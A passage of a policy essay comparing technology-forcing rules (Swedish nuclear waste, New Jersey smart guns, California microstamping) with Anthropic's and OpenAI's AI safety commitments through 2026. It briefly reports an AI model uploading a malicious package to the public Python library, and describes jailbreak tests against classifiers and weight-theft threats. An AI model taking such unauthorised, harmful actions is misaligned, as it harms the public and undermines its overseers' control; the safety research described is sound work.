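Sweden never carried out much of the approved plan. By 1980 it had decided against reprocessing, so it would not produce most of the glass cylinders the plan was designed to bury. The second KBS plan, for whole spent fuel, replaced the titanium canister with a copper one. Later versions relied more on the canister and the clay, because engineers accepted that the rock would have cracks.

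The industry nevertheless treated the matter as settled. In 1986, an organisation representing three power companies wrote that the law required owners to prove they could dispose of waste safely, and that "this proof has been provided" (quoted in a critical booklet by Åhäll, Lindström and colleagues). Sweden then had twelve working reactors but no site for the repository.

The strongest argument for the plan is that the work continued. A third plan followed in 1983, and the last two reactors received their licences based on it in 1984. That year a new law replaced the Stipulation Act. It made the industry responsible for building repositories and required it to submit a research programme to the government every three years. Nuclear companies also had to pay into a government-controlled waste fund. SKB, the waste company they own, opened an underground laboratory in 1995, chose a site at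 Forsmark, on the Baltic coast, in 2009, and applied for a licence in March 2011.

The application took more than a decade. Researchers in Stockholm had reported that copper could corrode in water even without oxygen, which SKB disputed. In 2018 Sweden's radiation safety regulator recommended approval, while its environmental court advised against it unless SKB resolved the doubts about the canister. The government approved the repository in January 2022, and the court granted an environmental permit in October 2024. Construction began in January 2025, 47 years after the first plan. SKB does not expect to bury any fuel until the 2030s.

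Sweden is therefore much closer to disposal than the United States. The Stipulation Act helped get the utilities started, but it is hard to credit with the rest of the progress, because its leverage over each reactor ended when the government allowed the owner to load fuel. After 1984 the fund, the industry's legal duty and the regular reviews kept the programme going, and a country could adopt all three without threatening to keep a reactor idle.

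Unlike a safeguard, a plan lowers the risk only if somebody carries it out and it works. Relying on a plan was more reasonable for nuclear waste than it would be for many other hazards, because spent fuel can sit in a pool or a cask for decades under supervision. That gave Sweden time to discover that its first canister and its first idea about rock needed changing. An AI company that intends to secure its model weights later doesn't have that time, because a thief can copy them on the first day.

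California's stricter test avoided the borehole problem, since no report or calculation could count as a demonstrated and approved method. But a California utility that wanted a reactor could do little to meet the test, however much it spent on research. Swedish reactor owners could do the work themselves, so they also had a strong incentive to argue that a plan was enough.

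## Handgun laws that waited for a new technology

California's nuclear law banned new reactors until a missing technique was developed. In 2002 New Jersey did the reverse with handguns, letting dealers sell ordinary ones until about three years after someone brought out a handgun that only its owner could fire. California passed a similar law in 2007 for pistols that stamp an identifying mark on every cartridge they fire. In both states, gun makers could keep selling their existing models by not producing the new technology.

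### New Jersey's trigger

A personalised handgun, or smart gun, fires only for an authorised user, recognised for instance by a fingerprint or a radio signal. Supporters hoped it would stop children from shooting someone with a gun they had found. According to findings in the New Jersey Legislature's *2017 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2017), the 2002 law was meant to encourage manufacturers to develop such guns. The state had also put $1 million into research, a fifth of what the federal government allocated that year.

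The New Jersey Legislature's *Chapter 130* (2002) and a later summary by the New Jersey Assembly Democrats describe how the mandate would start:

1. Every six months, the state attorney general had to report whether personalised handguns were available.
2. They counted as available once one manufacturer had delivered one production model to a dealer in New Jersey "or any other state". Prototypes did not count.
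3. Two years after a positive report, the state police would begin drawing up a list of approved models.
4. Three years after such guns became available, dealers could sell no other kind of handgun.

The law offered a large reward to the first company to sell a smart gun, since that company might briefly make the only handgun that New Jersey dealers could sell. But the company also needed dealers to stock the gun, and the first sale anywhere in the country threatened everyone else in the trade. Gun owners in other states who might not have objected to smart guns now had a reason to keep them out of stores, much as critics claim that AI companies have a reason not to declare that a capability threshold has been crossed.

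In 2014 a German company, Armatix, tried to sell Americans a .22-calibre pistol that worked only near a special wristwatch. A gun shop near Los Angeles backed away from it after an outcry from gun owners. In May a Maryland dealer said he would stock it, received death threats, and dropped the plan almost at once. Many of the protesters cited the New Jersey law.

Later that year New Jersey's attorney general concluded that the pistol did not meet the legal definition, because anyone could fire it while it was close enough to the watch. The dealers had therefore faced threats over a gun whose sale would not have triggered the mandate. *Smart Guns in New Jersey*, by the gun-control advocacy group Giffords, reports that the mandate was law from 2003 to 2019 but never took effect because the state found no qualifying gun on sale.

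### From a mandate to a duty to stock one model

The law's supporters decided that the trigger was a mistake. Senator Loretta Weinberg, who had helped to pass the law, sponsored a bill that would have required dealers to sell personalised handguns alongside ordinary ones. The bill passed both houses but died in January 2016 when the governor did not sign it, according to the New Jersey Legislature's record of *NJ S3249*.

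A similar bill, the New Jersey Legislature's *NJ S101* (2019), became law in July 2019. It repealed the mandate and set up a commission to approve personalised handguns. Under the New Jersey Legislature's *Availability of personalized handguns for purchase* (2023), each dealer must offer at least one approved gun within 60 days of the commission listing its first model. Dealers can keep selling other guns, so a new personalised handgun no longer threatens the rest of their business.

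New Jersey has been slow to implement the replacement law. The governor announced appointments to the commission in April 2021, nearly two years after the law passed (Office of Governor Phil Murphy, *Governor Murphy Announces Appointments to Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission*, 2021). The commission approved performance standards in June 2023. In April 2025 it was still creating a process for listing a gun, according to the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission (PHAC)*.

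It is hard to say how much the old mandate delayed smart guns. The mandate made selling one more dangerous, as the threats of 2014 show. But the technology also had its own problems, and the National Rifle Association's magazine was still calling it unreliable when the mandate ended (America's 1st Freedom's *N.J. Governor Signs Law to Require Firearm Retailers to Sell "Smart Guns"* (2019)). The company Biofire now sells a smart gun, so repeal may have helped, but sensors and batteries also improved in the meantime.

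### California's stamped cartridges

Microstamping uses a laser to engrave tiny characters inside a gun, usually on the tip of the firing pin. When the gun fires, the pin strikes the cartridge and stamps the characters onto it. A semiautomatic pistol then ejects the empty case, which the shooter often leaves behind. Police can read the characters under a microscope and look up the gun's registered owner without finding the gun.

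California's 2007 law required every new semiautomatic handgun model to mark each cartridge with the gun's make, model and serial number from two places in the gun. The rule was to take effect in 2010 if the state's Department of Justice certified that the technology was available to more than one manufacturer "unencumbered by any patent restrictions". The department issued the certificate on 17 May 2013. According to the California Supreme Court's *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. State of California* (2018), the department's lawyer later conceded that the certificate covered only the patents and did not confirm that the technology itself was available.

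New Jersey's mandate could start only once a dealer had a real product, so opponents could try to delay it by blocking that product. California's required only a finding about patents, so manufacturers could not delay it by producing nothing. But the state could then start the mandate without having seen a pistol that complied.

No manufacturer submitted one. California keeps a roster of handgun models that dealers may sell, and models already on it did not need the new feature. The table shows the roster's size, using figures from *Pena v. Lindley* (McKeown and Bybee, 2018), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2023), and the California Department of Justice's *AB 1191 and SB 965 Legislative Report 2026* (2026).

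| Date | Listings on the roster |
|---|---|
| End of 2013 | 1,273, including 883 semiautomatics |
| March 2017 | 744, including 496 semiautomatics |
| March 2023 | 832 |
| End of 2025 | 1,020 |

These counts are a rough guide, because the roster lists the same gun in two colours as two handguns, and a model can drop off when its maker stops paying the annual fee. New semiautomatic designs cannot explain the rise between 2017 and 2023, since the state approved none between May 2013 and March 2023.

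Exempting existing models kept handguns on sale, which made the law easier to defend in court. It also let makers keep selling in California without developing anything. Buyers who wanted a newer pistol could look for a second-hand one, often from police officers, who were exempt. One plaintiff testified that these second-hand pistols cost two or three times the price of a new gun in another state.

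The freeze also worked against California's other safety rules. Since 2007 new pistols had needed an indicator showing when the chamber was loaded and a device to stop the gun from firing with its magazine removed. Between 11 and 14 percent of American handguns came with both when the state adopted the rules. Judge Bybee called it "a totally perverse result" that after 2013 a new model with both features still could not go on sale unless it also stamped cartridges.

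In 2020 the legislature relaxed the rule to a single mark, because makers said they could not stamp from two places. It also required the state to remove three older pistols that lacked the required features from the roster for every new one added. This was meant to gradually shrink the exemption for older pistols, but it gave the industry another reason not to comply, since introducing one new model would mean losing three that were already selling. No stamping pistol had appeared by April 2023, according to the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *SB 452* (2023).

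### Impossibility as a legal defence

The National Shooting Sports Foundation, the gun industry's trade association, sued in state court after the 2013 certification. It relied on a maxim that has been in California's Civil Code since 1872, "The law never requires impossibilities." An appeals court agreed that the industry could try to prove that compliance was impossible and that, if it succeeded, a judge could strike down the requirement.

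In June 2018 the California Supreme Court reversed that decision. It assumed for the sake of argument that nobody could comply, but held that impossibility was no ground for voiding a statute. Judges could still use the maxim to interpret a law, for example by excusing someone who missed a filing deadline through no fault of their own, if the legislature would have wanted that. The court left open a constitutional challenge and a direct challenge to the 2013 certificate.

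Justice Chin agreed with the result but thought the majority had gone too far. The majority opinion also said that courts could not make exceptions for impossibility once the state had issued its certificate, although it had just explained that courts sometimes make such exceptions to other laws.

*California Supreme Court Rejects Ploy to Limit the Legislature's Authority* (2018), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, welcomed the ruling as a defence of technology-forcing statutes. That reading seems right, because under the industry's theory a company could defeat any such statute by proving that nobody could comply yet, which the legislature already knew. The foundation's lawyer, Larry Keane, told the Star Tribune that the court had misunderstood the foundation's aim, which was only to block enforcement until compliance became possible. That remedy would have been milder, but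 it would still have let the industry decide when the law took effect.

### The federal cases

Gun buyers had meanwhile sued in federal court, arguing that the rules violated their constitutional right to bear arms. In August 2018 a federal appeals court upheld the rules by two votes to one. Judge McKeown wrote for the majority that manufacturers could meet the standard and "have chosen not to", and compared their protests with the car industry's long resistance to airbags. She relied on evidence that the inventor, Todd Lizotte, had demonstrated microstamping with seven police departments, that it was accurate 96 percent of the time, and that it would add $3 to $10 to the cost of a gun.

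Bybee, dissenting on this point, accepted that stamping generally worked. He objected that California had since written a demanding test for new pistols, which the legislature had never seen, and that apparently nobody, including the state, had ever put a gun through it. He wanted a trial to find out whether any pistol could pass.

The trial that Bybee wanted never took place. In 2022 the US Supreme Court ruled that gun rules had to fit the country's historical tradition of regulation, however useful or feasible they were. In March 2023 a federal judge in *Boland v. Bonta* blocked the stamping rule and the two older safety requirements. He also found that broad-scale stamping was not technologically feasible. A second judge ruled similarly eleven days later and also blocked the three-for-one removals.

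The appeals court reinstated the two older requirements while it considers the case but left the stamping rule blocked. The parties were still waiting for a decision as of 3 September 2026, according to *New Handguns Added to California Roster Pursuant to Boland v. Bonta* (2026) by CRPA, a gun-rights group that is one of the plaintiffs. Meanwhile, new models have returned to the roster. The state added 117 handguns in 2025 and another 25 on 3 September 2026, including two versions of Biofire's smart gun. The stamping rule, meant to force the adoption of one new technology, would have kept out the smart guns that New Jersey had been trying to encourage.

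### The 2023 law

California rewrote its mandate in September 2023, six months after the injunction. The new version takes stamping out of the roster rules and applies to any semiautomatic pistol that a dealer receives, or a manufacturer makes, from 1 January 2028. A new copy of a 2005 model will then need a stamping part, so manufacturers will no longer be able to avoid the rule by making only old designs.

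It also makes the state less dependent on gun makers. Other companies can apply for a licence to produce the engraved firing pins, and a dealer or gunsmith can install one. These companies would profit from the mandate, so they have a reason to show that the technology works. The state must also use grants or contracts to help bring the parts to market.

The mandate still has two conditions, which the California Department of Justice sets out in *Senate Bill (SB) 452 Microstamping*. The department first had to find stamping technologically viable, which it did on 18 July 2025. By 1 July 2027 it must decide whether stamping parts are available at reasonable prices or stamping pistols are readily available to buy, and the mandate does not start unless it finds that at least one of these is true.

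### What the evidence can decide

The manufacturers said the technology did not work. Ruger's chief executive stated in court filings that there was "no workable microstamping technology today", and the head of Smith & Wesson said the law required more than the technology could do (Pew Pew Tactical). Legislators answered that the makers had refused to develop it. The 2023 bill's author wanted to break a "stalemate that has existed since 2007", and *What is microstamping and how does it work*, from the gun-control group Everytown, says that makers admitted in court that they could put the feature on firing pins.

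Both sides agree that an engraved pin can leave a readable code on a cartridge. Even Bybee accepted this. The big makers almost certainly never seriously tried to build a complying pistol, since the plaintiffs' own evidence in the federal case was that the makers had no plans to attempt it.

It is harder to judge whether the manufacturers would have succeeded. The best evidence against them is that they still produced nothing after 2020, when the state dropped the second mark they had called impossible. On the other hand, for almost ten years any company with a pistol that met all of California's rules could have offered the only new semiautomatic in the country's most populous state, and no newcomer tried either. In the 1970s, Honda and the catalyst suppliers had shown that Detroit was too pessimistic. Here, the main person arguing for feasibility was the inventor, who had demonstrated the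 marking but not a production pistol that passed the state's test. Fear of a boycott like the one Armatix faced could also have kept newcomers away.

In August 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reviewed the research for Congress without doing any experiments of its own. Cat Outdoors' *A Sharpening Stone Defeats the Tech California Wants on Every New Pistol* reports that some studies had found legible codes after as many as 2,500 rounds, but that results varied with the gun and the ammunition, and nobody had run a large independent blind trial. Industry representatives put the cost at more than $200 a gun, compared with Lizotte's estimate of $3 to $10. NRA-ILA's *Commerce Dept. Explains Why Unconstitutional Microstamping is Also Ineffective* (2026) quotes the agency as finding that anyone could remove the code with a sharpening stone or a small file, or replace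 the pin. Both publications oppose the mandate and chose quotations that support their position, but the points about missing trials and easy removal are specific and hard to dismiss.

California found that a pin can mark a cartridge, while NIST asked how often police could rely on the mark after wear, dirt and deliberate tampering, so their conclusions conflict less than they appear to. Neither answers Bybee's question about the old test. The new law may answer a version of that question, because anyone seeking a licence to make stamping parts must send samples to a certified laboratory for testing in a pistol.

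## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Unlike gun makers in New Jersey and California, Anthropic couldn't hold off a new requirement by building nothing new, because each more capable model it trained brought its next requirement closer. But Anthropic had written the requirements itself and could change them. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed it to stop if its safeguards fell behind its models. The version in force since July 2026 commits it to delay only in certain circumstances, which depend on its rivals' actions.

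### The 2023 ladder

The first policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Level 1 was for systems that posed no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program, and level 2 was for the chatbots of the time. A model reached level 3 if it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than a search engine or textbook would, or if it showed some ability to act on its own. Each level had its own safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model weights.

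Anthropic specified levels 2 and 3 in detail. It left level 4 and above "largely undefined", as Anthropic put it in 2026, because it was hard to name the right safeguards for models several generations away. It planned to fill the gap in stages, defining the tests for level 4 before training a level-3 model.

The promise to pause followed from this structure. Under the 2023 text, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not comply with the safeguards required at those models' level. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research institute, also describes this as a commitment to pause. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Including training made the promise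 much more demanding, since a company usually loses less by delaying a launch than by stopping its research.

The original escape clause let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and Anthropic's own AI could help prevent it. Anthropic would consult governments first and explain its decision publicly as far as it could.

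### The revisions of 2024 and 2025

Version 2.0, from October 2024, kept the promise but widened the escape clause to cover ordinary competitors. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this put the world at serious risk. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, it would publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

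Version 2.0 also changed how Anthropic decided whether a model had reached a threshold. The first policy relied on tests chosen in advance. The new version required staff to argue that a model was still far enough from the threshold, using whatever tests they thought best. Anthropic explained that its most accurate tests changed too often to specify in advance, and that fixed tests could miss new risks. Both points are fair, but outsiders can check a score against a fixed pass mark more easily than they can check an argument.

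That month Anthropic also disclosed how it had fallen short of the policy's first version. One round of tests had finished three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one area had not been designed to leave the safety margin the policy called for. These lapses were small, but in two cases Anthropic responded partly by relaxing the rule it had missed. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates.

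In March 2025, version 2.1 of the policy dropped Anthropic's plan to define the next level's tests before building models at the current level, because the company had found that dangerous abilities don't emerge in neat groups. Anthropic promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards.

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025 and narrowed the security requirement for level 3 by excluding all sophisticated insiders, rather than only highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from many people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeated the model's restrictions than from theft by one of the few employees capable of it.

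Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated its level-3 safeguards for the first time. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it had not established that it had. The argument about insiders may well be right, but Anthropic was still able to redefine its own standard about a week before having to meet it, which a carmaker in 1975 could not have done with the exhaust limit.

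### The classifiers

The best evidence that the policy forced a new technique is a set of filters called classifiers. These are separate AI models that screen users' questions and Claude's answers for help with chemical or biological weapons. In 2024 Karnofsky had described making models refuse such requests reliably as an open problem. By October of that year Anthropic was planning four layers of protection for level 3:

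1. Most users would get the standard restrictions, while vetted partners, such as safety testers, could get adjusted ones.
2. Classifiers would check each question and answer in real time. The answer classifier would update its score as Claude wrote, so that it could stop an answer partway through.
3. A slower system would review conversations afterwards. A cheap model would scan them and pass anything suspicious to a more capable one.
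4. Staff would look for new ways of defeating the restrictions, known as jailbreaks, and retrain the classifiers to block them.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports Anthropic's test of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts against a Claude model. Adding classifiers cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. The classifiers also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7 percent and led it to refuse an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary requests.

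People were a harder test than the computer-generated attempts. Volunteers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on every forbidden question, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack an improved version online. Within a week, four participants had got it to answer all eight forbidden questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. A successor, described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), reduced the extra computation to about 1 percent and refused 0.05 percent of real traffic.

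Anthropic credits its policy with this work, and says that it put the level-3 safeguards in place at a reasonable cost. It is believable that the policy led to the work, because classifiers use computing power and annoy some legitimate customers, so a company has little commercial reason to build them. The October 2024 plan also tied them explicitly to the level-3 standard. However, other companies later adopted similar classifiers, and Anthropic might have built them without the policy for fear of a scandal, though probably later.

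The technique was also feasible. Companies had used automated filters on text for years, and the remaining work was to make them accurate and cheap enough, a problem similar to making the catalytic converter durable.

### The mixed record on security

The record on protecting model weights is less clear. The 2024 plans included requiring several people to approve access to the weights, allowing only approved software on staff computers, and planting fake weights to catch intruders. Many of these measures were already in place when Anthropic published the list. But Anthropic met the level-3 standard only after changing it to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. In 2024 it had already dropped a level-2 commitment to protect against distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on Claude's answers.

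Outsiders also have much less evidence about the security of the company's model weights than about its classifiers. They can attack a classifier through the public product and count the successes, but they can't safely test weight security by trying to steal the weights, and a thief who succeeds has good reason to keep the theft secret.

### RAND's security levels

Before Anthropic abandoned its system of safety levels, it had said that level-4 security should stop states from stealing model weights, but it had not worked out how. The research organisation RAND had tried to describe what such protection would take in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The report defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop, and gave a rough budget for a single operation by each kind.

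| Level | Attackers it should stop | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | Up to $1 billion |

RAND called SL5 "currently not possible" and expected reaching it to require help from the national security community. Anthropic quoted this finding in February 2026 to show why it could not meet the highest levels of its policy alone. The government help Anthropic had counted on had not come, and it judged that the political climate had turned against regulation.

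The finding supports Anthropic's case less fully than the quotation suggests. The February 2026 policy recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", even for AI that can dramatically speed up AI research. RAND's "not possible" refers to the level above SL4, though SL4 would still be very hard for a company whose researchers need to use the weights every day. But the policy also calls for developers to show that top-tier states are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe by stealing a model, and SL4 would not be enough if one of those states made the theft a top priority.

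### Version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated Anthropic's own plan from its recommendations for the whole industry. The old policy had combined the two. The recommendations describe what Anthropic thinks each capability threshold calls for, and Anthropic's own plan is less demanding. Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

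A developer should make a strong argument that its models are safe, instead of following lists of required safeguards. Anthropic publishes its goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress toward them, but it does not treat them as hard commitments. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify the risk.

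Some commitments to delay survive in an appendix, which covers three situations:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.
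- If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

This list omits the most likely situation, in which a competitor is a few months behind and has weak safeguards. Anthropic then has neither a clear lead nor careful rivals, so the appendix does not require it to delay. The 2024 escape clause required a delay unless a rival's conduct excused Anthropic from it, whereas since February 2026 Anthropic has had to delay only if its rivals are far behind or similarly careful.

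Anthropic did add an approval requirement for cases where it goes ahead with a risky model largely because other companies' models are already dangerous. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that has no financial stake in Anthropic and appoints some of its directors, must both approve the Risk Report. In other cases, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy can approve the report.

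### Karnofsky's case for dropping the pause

Karnofsky, who had promoted if-then commitments in 2024 and joined Anthropic the next year, defended the removal of the implied pause. He argued that a company responds best to ambitious but achievable goals. Engineers can plan and hire for a standard they can see how to reach, as they did with the classifiers.

The Roadmap gives this argument some support. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find flaws. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic met the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run from April to September. But it already had a technical route in mind when it set the goal. Targets based on what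 a company expects to achieve have the same problem as the cellulosic biofuel quota, which fell whenever the forecast did.

His second argument is that a requirement that can't be met distorts risk assessment. If admitting that a model has crossed a threshold would shut down the company's research, the staff who make that judgment are under pressure to find that it hasn't. Anthropic was approaching this point under the old policy. On 10 February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, one of the policy's thresholds. It added that ruling out that ability was becoming harder and relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like", and it replaced the policy two weeks later.

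The evidence of danger has also been more ambiguous than the 2023 policy assumed. By 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this neither ruled out the danger nor proved it. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still unclear. By the time such studies finished, more powerful models had come out. A company that stopped because of evidence like this would have trouble persuading others to stop too.

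The last argument, about competition, is that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful company loses the chance to study the most capable models and to influence the industry. Version 3.0 gives this as the main reason for the change, though Anthropic acknowledged that the situation "has not yet arisen".

### The critics' reply

Critics objected that other people had relied on the promise. Employees had taken jobs at Anthropic partly because of its safety policies, and officials may have seen less need for a law if companies had already agreed to stop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, confirms the first point in general terms in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell its competitors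 that. Such a reputation is worth less if the company can later drop the practice.

Anthropic answers that it always called the policy a living document and that it revised the policy openly, before reaching the higher levels. That is a good defence against a charge of deception, but withdrawing a commitment just before it would apply protects people who had counted on the pause no better than breaking it would.

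It also strengthens the other main objection, that a commitment binds nobody if its author can rewrite it. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, but it doesn't have to give advance notice or get anyone else's agreement. Congress also rewrote its exhaust limits repeatedly, but the carmakers had to persuade it first, in public and against opposition.

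Anthropic had at least two alternatives in February 2026. It could have kept the old promise and prepared to stop. That would have tested whether a pause by one company could influence governments or rivals, at the risk of losing its position without achieving this. It could also have defined level 4 so loosely that it was sure to comply. Anthropic considered this but rejected it as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

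Loosening the definition would have been the worst of the three courses, because outsiders would have believed in a protection that didn't exist. The choice between the other two depends on how likely one developer's pause is to change what others do, and nobody has paused alone long enough to find out. Anthropic's decision at least gave readers an accurate picture of what it would and would not do. But the company could have committed more firmly on matters that don't depend on its rivals, such as giving several months' notice before weakening a requirement.

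### The version in force and the November finding

Four smaller revisions followed between April and July 2026. Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it to. Version 3.2 let the trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from 8 July, is now in force.

The most important changes are to the threshold for automated AI research, because a model that crosses it counts as "highly capable" and the commitments on delay cover such models. In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic has since replaced this test with two others, either of which is sufficient. The first is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.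 The second is met if AI progress is running at twice its normal rate, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research.

In the policy's example of doubling, developers in a normal year use 3 times as much computing power and their methods become 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. Two such years give a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times, so progress has doubled if a single year gives about that much. The normal rate is the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. If progress was already faster in 2025 for reasons other than help from AI, this threshold is harder to cross than the one based on 2018 to 2024.

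Version 3.4 added that the threshold is not met if AI only offsets a slowdown elsewhere, so that overall progress stays level. Anthropic made this change because it wants to detect AI progress driving further AI progress, which would show up as acceleration.

By then Anthropic's models were close to the threshold. The nonprofit METR examined confidential data on the models Anthropic had on 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low but thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic had publicly put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures. In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean a yearly gain of about 76 times, compared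 with 81 times for a factor of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its share sale that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based the finding on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain. Zinner found no separate announcement of the finding and notes that Anthropic had withheld some of the forecasts, so readers could not judge it.

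The finding has few automatic consequences. Anthropic has to carry out the plans it had already listed, such as recording all its critical development work and using AI to search the records for threats from staff or AI systems. It must also get an outside review if it removes important information from a Risk Report. It would have to delay only in the situations listed in the appendix.

A similar finding would have had more serious consequences under version 2.2, which also had a threshold for dramatically faster AI progress and required at least level-4 security, against theft by states, for any model that crossed it. The definitions differ, so it isn't certain that the old policy would have stopped Anthropic in November, about nine months after the company gave up its promise.

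This episode fits Karnofsky's argument, which implies that a company will more readily admit to crossing a threshold once the admission is no longer ruinous. Anthropic did so based on a forecast, without waiting for proof. A critic can answer that the admission came easily because it required so little. The setting also matters, because a company selling shares can be sued if it leaves out an important risk.

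### The November 2026 delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation in full. Anthropic had decided that the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". It wanted the extra weeks mainly to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend.

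Amodei added that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision, though there had been incidents that year. Gangwar (2026) recalls in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the real public library of Python software.

Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety measures could catch up. The filters against misuse, the policy's clearest success, were among the measures that needed more work. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop later ones, which gives staff time to notice a problem before the model can affect its successors.

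In the explanation StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei presents the delay as Anthropic's own decision and mentions no threshold or requirement in the policy. He still calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. He wants the industry to slow down together, and his essay proposes legal speed limits.

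A commenter under StanislavKrym's post used a numerical example to argue against Anthropic stopping alone. Suppose the transition to advanced AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic leads it and a 60 percent chance if someone else does. Dropping out would then make the expected outcome worse, even for people who think a 20 percent risk of disaster is terrible. The argument depends on Anthropic's belief that it would lead the transition better than others, because the advantage disappears if the two figures are equal. It also applies much less to a delay short enough for Anthropic to keep its place than to leaving the race altogether.

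Another commenter asked whether the delay was real. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and been about to spend the time and computing power on later training stages anyway. Outsiders can't easily check this because they don't know the original schedule.

Six weeks is a long time in an industry where, according to Amodei, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay probably postpones dangerous AI by much less than six weeks, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research and most work at other companies continue, although OpenAI also slowed down that autumn. Better security for the weights could still justify the delay, since it protects Anthropic's next model regardless of when other companies build theirs.

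The delay weakens the claim that competition prevents a single company from waiting. Anthropic waited six weeks, and did so days after the largest share sale on record, when investors were watching closely. But it chose the length of the delay itself, and it has not published a test that its security and alignment must pass before training begins in January.

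## OpenAI's Critical threshold and the Astra model

No model had clearly tested Anthropic's promise to pause when the company dropped it. OpenAI still had a similar promise in force in August 2026, when it found that it could not rule out that a new model, Astra, had crossed the company's highest cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI had never specified the safeguards such a model would need. It slowed parts of its work, wrote stricter requirements over the next few weeks, and released Astra on 3 September.

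### The 2023 rule

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded the risk from each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, the model's ability to act on its own, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI planned to run the same tests on each model with and without safeguards. It could release a model only if the version with safeguards scored medium or below, and could develop it further only if that version scored high or below.

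OpenAI could keep developing a model with critical abilities if safeguards brought its score down to high. The safeguards had to be in place by the time the model reached the critical level, and a forecast that it would was enough to trigger the rule. OpenAI could keep working to make the model safer in the meantime.

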